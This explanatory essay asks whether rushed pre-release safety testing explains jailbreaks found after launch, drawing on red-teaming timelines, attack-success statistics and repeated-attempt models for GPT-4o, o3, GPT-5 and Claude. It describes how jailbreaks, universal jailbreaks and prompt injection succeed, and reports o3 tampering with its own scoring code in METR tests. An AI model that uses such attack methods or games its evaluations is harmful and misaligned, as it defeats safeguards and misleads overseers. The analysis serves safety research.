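# Does shortened safety testing explain the jailbreak weaknesses found after AI models launch?

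## The claim and what it requires

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Before a release, employees and hired outsiders test the model, partly to see whether those refusals hold. After the release, anyone can try, and people regularly get new models to give answers the developer meant to block, sometimes within days. Journalists have also reported that some developers hurry their testing to meet a launch date. One explanation that fits both facts is that the weaknesses got through because the testers ran out of time.

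OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, compressed one set of safety tests of its model GPT-4o into a single week before a May 2024 launch, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 400 outside testers and experts put in over 5,000 hours. (A system card, or model card, is the developer's published report on a model's testing and limits.) At least three groups of researchers still claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5, SC Media reported. Long testing therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will resist jailbreaks, and whether short testing makes it more vulnerable depends on what the testers did with their time.

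### Terms

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to produce something its developer has trained or set it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. It is much more serious because an attacker who has it doesn't need to find a new method for each request. A refusal policy is the developer's set of rules for which requests the model should decline.

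The safeguards that block harmful answers are refusal training, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation), and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. An attack can defeat one of these and fail against another. OpenAI reported that, before GPT-5's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found several attacks that overcame the model's own refusals but produced text that a classifier then flagged. Whether these attacks count as "jailbreaking GPT-5" depends on whether "GPT-5" means the model or the whole product.

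The usual measure of jailbreak weakness is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. If testers send a model 200 such prompts and 20 succeed, the rate is 10%. A jailbreak regression occurs when a new model gives harmful answers more often than its predecessor under the same attacks and comparable conditions. If the new model gives harmful answers to 50 of the same 200 prompts, its rate is 25% and it has regressed. If it gives 22, the difference could easily be due to chance.

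Jailbreak success rates need to be measured under comparable conditions before they can be meaningfully compared. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. One problem is that many studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study that sent each request once reported 31% for the same model. The judges and settings were not identical, so the gap is not exact, but it is not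 evidence that the model changed.

The other trouble is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer was harmful. Judges make two kinds of mistake, and the measured rate mixes them:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose half of all jailbreak attempts actually succeed on each of two models. The judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, while for the second model those rates are 76% and 16%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, which looks like a large regression even though the models are equally weak.

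The testing window is the calendar time between testers getting a model and its release, while tester-hours are the hours they work in that time. Windows of similar length can contain very different amounts of work. During GPT-5's testing, the research organisation FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking the model, while 19 testers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours, nearly five times as many, over ten days.

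### Four kinds of work before a release

"Safety testing" covers at least four kinds of work, and a developer can cut one of them without touching the rest.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons, not how easily an attacker can get past its refusals. Testers often use a version with the refusals weakened or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. OpenAI used such a "helpful-only" variant in GPT-5's biological tests. Testing this kind of variant does not show how easy the released model is to jailbreak, because there is little left to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats evaluating safeguards as a separate task from evaluating capabilities.

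Red teaming means people or programs attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. In open-ended red teaming, the attackers follow no fixed script and may find kinds of failure that nobody had listed. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Testers found a class of inputs that slipped past the block on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. The work is slow and costly. Its results also go out of date, because testers often get a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the released version. A weakness in an early checkpoint may be gone by launch, and later training may introduce one that the early testers could not have found.

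A regression suite is a fixed set of known attacks that the developer runs on each new version to see whether it does worse than the last. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns human red teamers' prompts into automatic tests that it can repeat quickly and cheaply. OpenAI built the jailbreak test in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) from earlier red-teaming exercises, to replace an older benchmark with a harder one. Of the four kinds of work, this one probably suffers least from a short testing window because machines do most of it, but it covers only attacks that somebody has already found.

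Testing the final safeguards means attacking the complete system that users will get, with its classifiers and system prompt in place. Earlier tests cannot replace this. Ahmad and colleagues note that models with partial protections do not represent the safety of the released product, and that even a version with all its protections may lack the monitoring and enforcement that come with real use. This testing has to wait until the system is nearly finished, so it falls in the last days before launch, when a fixed launch date is most likely to cut the testing short.

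### The four links

Spelled out, the claim that shortened testing explains a jailbreak weakness runs like this:

1. The developer shortened the testing of the model.
2. The part that it shortened was the part that finds jailbreaks.
3. The new model really was weaker against jailbreaks than its predecessor.
4. With more time, the developer would have both found the fault and fixed it.

The explanation needs all four links to hold, which makes it less likely than it sounds. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only 24%.

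The claim requires that testing was shortened. Evidence for this can come from people who did the tests, dates in system cards, and statements by the developer. It has to include a point of comparison, because a company that always tests for a week hasn't shortened its testing. Staffing also matters, since a company that halves the testing period but doubles the staff may lose no tester-hours.

To judge whether the shortened testing was the part that finds jailbreaks, one needs to know which of the four kinds of work the developer cut and which checkpoint the testers used. The tests squeezed into one week for GPT-4o were dangerous-capability evaluations, while the external red teaming described in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) was a separate programme with its own timetable. A rushed capability evaluation could still matter indirectly. OpenAI switched on its special biological safeguards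 for GPT-5 because it had decided to treat the model as highly capable in biology, so a mistaken low rating might leave a model with weaker protection. That is a different explanation from testers missing a jailbreak for lack of time, and it would need its own evidence.

To show whether a new model is weaker than the old one, testers must run the same attacks on both, with equal numbers of tries and a judge that errs equally on each. The requests must also be ones that the refusal policy forbids. On a set of difficult conversations about hateful content, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for safe answers, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. This was not a jailbreak test, and the explanation is OpenAI's account of its own product, but an outsider who ran the same prompts without knowing the policy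 could well have reported a regression.

News that someone jailbroke a model within a day of launch does not meet this standard. Chouldechova and colleagues call such a find an "existence proof", which shows that a harmful answer can be obtained but not how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't show whether the model's predecessor would fall to the same attack just as fast. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested, though the effort required varied. Of two leading systems released six months apart, one took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak with a publicly known attack and the other took more than 7 hours and a new attack, yet both would have counted as "jailbroken within a day".

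Short testing may leave old weaknesses in place, which is a weaker claim that doesn't require this link. But if the previous model had the same weakness after a longer test, the length of the test is a poor explanation for it.

The hardest link to support is that more time would have led to a fix, because it concerns something that did not happen. It also contains two claims that people tend to treat as one, that testers would have found the fault and that developers would have fixed it. Finding a fault takes attackers, attempts and some luck. Fixing it takes engineers, a repair that does not block too many harmless requests, another round of tests to check the repair, and managers willing to wait for the result.

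Testers evidently had enough time to find a weakness in GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, but they could not confirm that it had been fixed. In six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. It disclosed that the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version sent to the institute had a configuration fault. OpenAI also reported that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity attacks from its other cyber testing campaigns. With GPT-5, the institute had found one jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and on launch day OpenAI described it as still "being patched".

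Other findings did lead to at least partial repairs before release. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking GPT-5's connections to services such as email, using instructions hidden in material the model reads. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI changed its safeguards before release but left some of the other risks for later. Extra time can therefore allow repairs, though how many depends on what the developer does with the findings.

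To judge whether shortened testing explains a weakness, it helps to know how hard the weakness was to find, whether the developer already knew of it, and what the developer did about similar ones. If a published attack succeeds in 10 minutes, that suggests the developer skipped a quick test or didn't act on a result, more than that it lacked time. Shortened testing is a more plausible explanation for a weakness that takes specialists many hours to find, since a few more days of testing might have exposed it. Even then, a fix may not last. The UK AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly after release, because safeguards that were strong enough at launch may not withstand jailbreaks that appear later.

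### Rival causes

Four other things can produce a weakness, or the appearance of one, after a launch. A release may give users a new way to reach the model, as GPT-4o did with live voice, and so expose it to attacks that were impossible on the old product. The developer may loosen its refusal policy, or move from outright refusals to partial answers as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and an outsider who scores by the old rules will then count permitted answers as failures. The developer may also know of a fault and release the model anyway. OpenAI released the faster of its two main GPT-5 models despite a statistically significant drop in its handling of threatening hate speech, and promised improvements. Finally, the older model may look strong only because its developer has spent a year patching it against public attacks. This could be true in OpenAI's own tables, which give scores for the latest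 versions of older models rather than the versions it launched.

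## What more testing time can find

How much extra testing time helps depends mostly on how rare the fault is. Suppose that each attempt to jailbreak a model has the same small chance p of hitting a particular fault, and that one attempt has no effect on the next. A single attempt misses with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − p)^n

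In an invented example, a developer has 100 testers who each make 10 jailbreak attempts an hour and work 40 hours a week. They make 40,000 attempts in one week and 240,000 in six. After the launch, the public makes 100 million attempts.

| Chance per attempt | Testers find it in one week | Testers find it in six weeks | If they miss it in week one, they find it in the next five | The public finds it |
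|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33% | 91% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 4% | 21% | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.4% | 2.4% | 2% | nearly 100% |

The length of the testing window matters mainly for faults of middling rarity, because one week is enough to find the most common faults and six weeks is far too short to find the rarest. In this example, the five extra weeks raise the chance of finding a fault by at most 58 percentage points, for a fault that about 1 attempt in 110,000 would hit. They raise it by more than 20 points only for faults that between roughly 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 850,000 attempts would hit. Hiring ten times as many testers would shift that range to faults ten times rarer, since the formula depends only on the number of attempts, not the number of days.

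The fourth column matters most for weaknesses that outsiders find after a launch, because testers have usually already missed them. Five more weeks of testing would probably have exposed a 1-in-100,000 fault, but almost certainly not a 1-in-10-million one. The public finds both kinds, so the discovery of a jailbreak after launch doesn't show which kind it was. The number of attempts outsiders needed would be a better guide.

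### When the chance varies

The formula's weakest assumption is that p has a single value. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has measured how success grows with repeated attempts at prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Prompt injection differs slightly from a jailbreak, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%.

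The formula also overestimates the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 in one setting described by VentureBeat, where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have passed 98% by the twentieth. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for Claude Opus 5, a more robust model. Independent attempts would reach about 3% within 15.

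The likely reason is that some targets can be broken almost at once while others resist for a very long time, a difference the average hides. This variation reduces how many more faults testers can find in extra weeks. Suppose that half of the faults in the 1-in-100,000 row had a chance of 1 in 50,000, and that the other half were practically impossible for the testers to find. The average chance would be the same, but testers would find 28% of the faults in one week and 50% in six, instead of 33% and 91%.

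Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled this variation in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They ran three automated attacks on 159 harmful requests, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as targets. In their model, the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α. With α at 0.4, the value in one of their simulations, six times as many attempts would multiply that share by 6^−0.4, or about one half. Six weeks of testing would therefore leave about half as many of these requests as one week.

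Feng and colleagues fitted this model to 100 attempts per request and used it to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method that put each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts. The simpler method treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as permanently safe. A testing team can make the same mistake if it finds no jailbreak in a week of testing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Even if those attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a success chance of up to about 1.5% per attempt (at 95% confidence).

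### Forecasting from a small test

A short test can help predict failures that don't occur during it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small batches of queries to predict what would happen in batches up to a thousand times larger.

Their method separates two sources of chance that p combines: which query the attacker sends and which answer the model gives, since a model can answer the same query differently each time. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, or roughly how often the best jailbreak in a batch of that size works.

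If the model answers each of n queries once, and the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the detection formula with a separate chance for each attempt. Jones and colleagues found that the overall chance can be high even when no single query works reliably.

To forecast the worst-query risk, they give each query a score, ψ = −log(−log p), where p is now the query's elicitation probability. The score rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows three possible shapes for the top end of such a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, hence the name "Gumbel-tail method". At the top end of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line:

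log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries exceed a higher score. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and putting this into the line gives

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Because a is negative, the top score rises linearly with log n, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises it by the same amount. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the small batch and extend the line.

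A harmless-looking result can change quickly as the number of queries grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in a million. A tester who sent each query once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Extending the line gives a probability of about 1 in 32,000 for the most effective of 10,000 queries, and about 1 in 2,400 for the most effective of 100,000.

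Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances and generated 100,000 queries about each. They measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models from which Anthropic trained them. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the true worst-query risk. Across all batch sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have missed badly. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time.

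Most of these measurements tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but isn't the same as the probability of a useful answer. In a smaller experiment that was closer to a normal jailbreak test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The method predicted 75% of the cases where no query in the small batch worked more than half the time but one in the large batch did.

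A short testing window is therefore a rather poor excuse for missing weaknesses of this sort. A team with 900 queries and enough computing power can estimate what 90,000 queries would reveal without waiting to send them. But the method works only if both batches come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers or users who behave differently from testers. They also stopped at batches of 90,000 for the worst-query forecasts, while they estimate that deployed models receive billions of queries a day.

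### What people find per attempt and per hour

Human attackers adjust each attempt in light of the last answer and copy methods that worked for others. Both habits help testers and outsiders find faults faster, but copying probably helps outsiders more, because a published method can spread to thousands of people in a day. Copying also means that 100 million public attempts contain far fewer than 100 million separate ideas, so the last column of the table overstates the chance of finding the rarest faults.

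Testers' prompts may also differ from users' prompts in ways that more time doesn't fix. If nobody on the testing team speaks a certain language or tries a certain feature, the team has no chance of finding faults that depend on it, whether it tests for one week or six.

Ordinary jailbreaks, though, have often been easy to find. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had 40 red teamers attack o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. The attackers worked at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced, and collected 20 successful prompts at each. They needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and about 23 at the highest. At a success rate of 1 in 23, 100 attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success, and one tester from the invented team would make that many in ten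 hours. A developer whose model fails this often will find out in the first week of testing, so if the weakness is still there at launch, the developer knew about it but hadn't fixed it. The attacks covered four kinds of content and weren't universal jailbreaks, which are usually much harder to find.

The experiment also suggests that a successful attack often depends on the exact system that testers attacked. Prompts that succeeded at one level of reasoning effort worked only 19% to 36% of the time when Zaremba and colleagues reused them at the other levels. If changing a setting can make so many attacks fail, testing an early checkpoint may be less useful than spending the same number of weeks on the final one.

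A larger dataset comes from Crucible, a website where the security company Dreadnode invites people to break protected models. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Many of the challenges involve extracting a secret, so they are at most loosely related to jailbreaks. About 2% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, but users solved 49% of the challenges they took up. The median time spent was 22 minutes on solved challenges and 42 minutes on unsolved ones. On these figures, most successes come early and many of the longer efforts fail.

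The results of testing also depend on who does it. On Crucible, 41% of users never solved a challenge, and the busiest user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total. A developer that doubles its tester-hours may gain less by keeping the same people for longer than by bringing in new people, who can find weaknesses the first group never would.

Automation increases the amount of testing that fits into a given period even more. Automated sessions on Crucible averaged 472 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of their challenges, while those who worked only by hand solved 47.6%. The comparison isn't clean, because users chose when to automate, and Mulla and colleagues note that they tended to do so on harder problems. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*,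 Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave both approaches the same number of queries against GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Their automated system found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, and the human experts found 12. Wei and colleagues were testing their own system, and many of the vulnerabilities were data leaks, tool misuse or other problems besides jailbreaks. If an advantage of almost four to one carried over to jailbreaks, automating a manual test would add more than extending it from one week to three.

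The case for extra testing time is strongest for universal jailbreaks of well-protected systems. According to an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The total is about 16 hours per person, and 75 people working full-time could have done the same number of hours in a week. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and that participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting faults, found one universal jailbreak.

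For a later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of human red teaming without a universal jailbreak. It measures robustness partly by the rate at which attackers find vulnerabilities and the shortest time any attacker needed. Universal jailbreaks may still exist. If testers find them at a steady rate, the result is compatible with one find per 570 hours or so. At that rate, ten testers working one more week would have about an even chance of finding one. At a tenth of that rate, the chance would be about 7%.

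### When there are too many faults to remove

The calculations so far cover one fault at a time, but a model may have thousands. Security researchers faced this problem in ordinary software long ago. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) notes that Eric Rescorla asked in 2004 whether finding security holes was a good idea at all. He observed that if bugs are dense, removing one barely changes how many remain.

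Suppose a model has 1,000 separate faults, each attempt has a 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting any given one, and the developer repairs everything its testers find. About 670 faults would remain after one week of testing by the invented team, and about 91 after six weeks. An outsider would then need about 150 attempts to find a fault after the one-week test, or about 1,100 after the six-week test. The longer test makes the model seven times harder to break, which would lower the attack success rate. But a few dozen enthusiasts can make 1,100 attempts in an afternoon, so the news would report a jailbreak after launch in both cases.

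The example assumes that each repair removes only one fault. Extra testing time is worth more if a repair blocks a whole class of attacks, as OpenAI's strengthened block on sexual images was meant to do for DALL-E, and less if a slight variation on the same attack still works. Zaremba and colleagues compare the present state of defence to "whack-a-mole", in which developers train models against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

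### Known attacks take hours to test

A short testing window is least convincing as an explanation when the attack was already known. Testers then only need to run old attacks on the new model, as a regression suite does, rather than discover new ones.

Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers with 60 forbidden requests to make a suite of 2,100 prompts, and used a program to grade the answers. If each answer takes ten seconds and the developer sends 100 prompts at a time, the suite runs in three and a half minutes. Running every prompt 100 times, to catch answers that are only occasionally harmful, would take just under six hours. These speeds are assumptions, but even if the work took ten times as long, it would fit in a one-week window.

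Some parts of testing take longer. Graders are imperfect, and Zaremba and colleagues note that even human evaluators often struggle to agree on whether an answer to an ambiguous request breaks the rules. Staff may need days to work out whether a surprising result means the model got worse or the refusal policy changed. The developer also has to run the suite on the final checkpoint with the final safeguards in place, and again after any repair. A last-minute change to the model could leave no time for these runs.

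If a new model is more vulnerable than its predecessor to a jailbreak that was public for months before launch, the weakness is hard to blame on too little time to find it. More likely, the developer never ran the attack, ran it on a different checkpoint, or saw the result and released the model anyway. Lack of time could still explain why the developer didn't fix the weakness, but in that case the developer knew about it when choosing the launch date.

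## Reports and records of how long testing lasted

Claims that developers rush safety testing come mostly from employees and contractors who talked to journalists, usually anonymously. Developers and outside testers have also published dates in system cards and reports. These dates are often more useful than the interviews because most refer to a particular test, while someone who complains that "testing" took a week could mean any of the four kinds of work.

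### GPT-4o

In 2024 three people told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol before GPT-4o's launch in May. They spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. According to the report in the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before this testing had begun, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

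The protocol was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking catastrophic risks. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself. These tests measured dangerous capabilities, not resistance to jailbreaks, and some participants in the biology study used a version that OpenAI had trained to answer dangerous questions directly.

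Both sides agree that the evaluations took one week, but they disagree about whether that was enough. A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed the length to the Post. He called the timing "squeezed" but said that it was enough to complete the tests. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and promised more time for testing in future.

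The representative said that his team prepared for that week by starting dry runs a few weeks ahead and having human evaluators stand by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team saved time on preparation but had less time to think about the results. It had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the scores and recommends changes, that the group would have to work quickly.

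Some of the published evaluations can't have fitted into the week. In one persuasion study, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people to measure how GPT-4o's voice affected their opinions, then asked about those opinions again a week later. The system card describes evaluations throughout training and a "final sweep" before launch, and the testing done in that one week was probably the final sweep.

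OpenAI also had a fallback plan. In April the representative and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. This weakens the suspicion that OpenAI would have had to ignore a bad result to keep its launch date, at least for catastrophic risks. The plan offered less protection against jailbreaks, since an earlier version of the same model could easily have the same weakness.

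Two outside groups tested GPT-4o after the text version had launched. METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, gave the model 86 long tasks and found no significant increase in autonomous ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could scheme against its developers with catastrophic results. Neither result suggests that the hurried week produced a wrong rating for autonomy. Neither group repeated the tests for biology or persuasion.

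#### The red-teaming timetable

Red teaming, the work most likely to find jailbreaks, had a different schedule. OpenAI gave more than 100 external red teamers access to versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, starting about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May and ending about six weeks after it.

The red teaming had four phases:

- Ten people tried early checkpoints that took in and produced text and audio, one exchange at a time.
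- Thirty people tested checkpoints with early safety measures, using images as well and holding longer conversations.
- Sixty-five people tested later checkpoints and release candidates with improved safety measures.
- Sixty-five people tested final candidates through the voice mode of the iPhone app, in real time.

OpenAI didn't date the individual phases, so outsiders can't tell how far the red teamers had got by 13 May. The launch that day covered only text output, but much of the red teaming concerned speech. For text and images, OpenAI reported only that it had found no risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4. Ten weeks is therefore a generous estimate of the time red teamers spent on the product that launched in May.

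Testing of GPT-4o still lasted much longer than one week, so the compressed week of testing is a poor explanation for any jailbreak later found in the model.

The Post also quoted two former employees by name. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had led a team working on the long-term risks of far more advanced AI, so his remark is better evidence about the company's priorities than about a particular test. William Saunders described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates, but he had resigned in February, before GPT-4o's external red teaming began, so he can speak only to OpenAI's habits before this launch.

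### o3

In April 2025, a few days before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to run evaluations, where it had once allowed months. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes the eight as staff or third-party testers who themselves had "just days". Investing.com's description gives the report weaker support, because people familiar with a process may be repeating what testers told them.

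According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, and a current tester called the cut "reckless". They spoke before o3 came out, so they weren't trying to assign blame for a jailbreak already in the news. The timing makes their complaint more credible as a description of working conditions, but it also means they couldn't yet know what the short tests had missed.

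The usual comparison is with GPT-4, released in March 2023 after six months of testing. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. This is the best testimony in favor of long testing periods, since a test lasting a few days would presumably have missed those capabilities. However, it is one person's recollection, and it concerns capabilities, not jailbreaks. The discovery may also have come late because nobody had thought of the right test sooner, not because it took two months of attempts.

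The comparison between six months and a few days is also uneven, because six months was the length of the whole testing effort for GPT-4, while "days" describes the time that particular testers had with the newer models. OpenAI has reported that it began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but not how long each expert had access. GPT-4o would have had ten weeks of testing if measured the same way as GPT-4, but only one week if measured by its Preparedness tests.

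Testers complained about the depth of the work as well as the time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes tests in which OpenAI gives a model extra training on specialised data to see whether someone could adapt it to help make biological weapons. OpenAI had committed to such tests but, according to the Financial Times, had run them only on older and less capable models. This would be a serious gap in testing for dangerous capabilities, but it wouldn't explain ordinary jailbreaks, which don't involve retraining the model.

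The complaint about checkpoints is more relevant to jailbreaks. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test one version of a model and release another, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may be a fair defence for capability tests, since a model that can't plan a cyberattack is unlikely to learn how in its last week of training. It is less convincing for refusals, which developers adjust until late in development and which small changes can affect a great deal. For example, Zaremba and colleagues found that most attacks on o1-preview stopped working at a different level of reasoning effort.

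Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, but he gave no figures that an outsider could check. OpenAI also pointed to automation, which is a reasonable answer for known attacks but less so for new ones.

#### METR's record

The most exact figures for o3 are for METR's testing. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), OpenAI states that METR's work "spanned 15 days" and used earlier checkpoints. METR's own report, which the Substack writer miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, says the work took place "over only three weeks". The two figures may agree, since three weeks contain 15 working days. METR's use of "only" suggests that METR wanted more time.

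METR still found problems in that time. In 5 of 24 runs of one programming task, o3 tampered with the code that scored its work. But METR tested autonomous abilities, so the length of its testing period doesn't show how long anyone spent on jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's summary, METR also thinks that tests on a finished model can give only limited assurance, however well they go, and would like to see testing during development. Extra days of testing before launch would not address that concern.

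The entry in the o3 system card most relevant to jailbreaks is undated. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute "an early version of the safeguards" to test. OpenAI also had red teamers compare o3's handling of images with that of older models, without telling them which model was which, and ran its existing jailbreak tests. All of this work could have found jailbreaks, but the system card doesn't give the length of any of it.

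Dates published by METR and OpenAI show that METR had longer to test OpenAI's later models. It had 6 days with o1-preview in September 2024 and 7 days with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, then 15 days or three weeks with o3 and three weeks with GPT-5. The tests were broadly of the same kind, and METR had at least twice as long with o3 as with either earlier model. The Financial Times could still be right that OpenAI shortened testing for o3, because its sources may have included internal teams or other outside groups that had less time than METR.

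### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, Fortune, 2025) compares the omission with promises Google made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The White House commitments covered reports on major releases, including adversarial testing results. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that the documents were "forthcoming".

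A six-page model card followed on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he saw two possible explanations. Either Google hadn't finished its safety testing before the release and still hadn't, or it had the results but now had a policy of withholding them until a model was available to all its users.

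Bankston's second explanation fits better with Google's stated plans. Google officially called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" and promised a fuller technical report with the final version, and a more complete safety report once per "model family". The first explanation fits less well with Google's statement, but it is still possible. The spokesperson said that Google had run certain kinds of test before release, but not that it had completed every test it planned, and gave no dates or durations.

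Google also did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK institute or its American counterpart had tested the model. It had sent earlier Gemini models to the UK institute. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They complained about what Google had disclosed and offered no new evidence about how long its testing had lasted.

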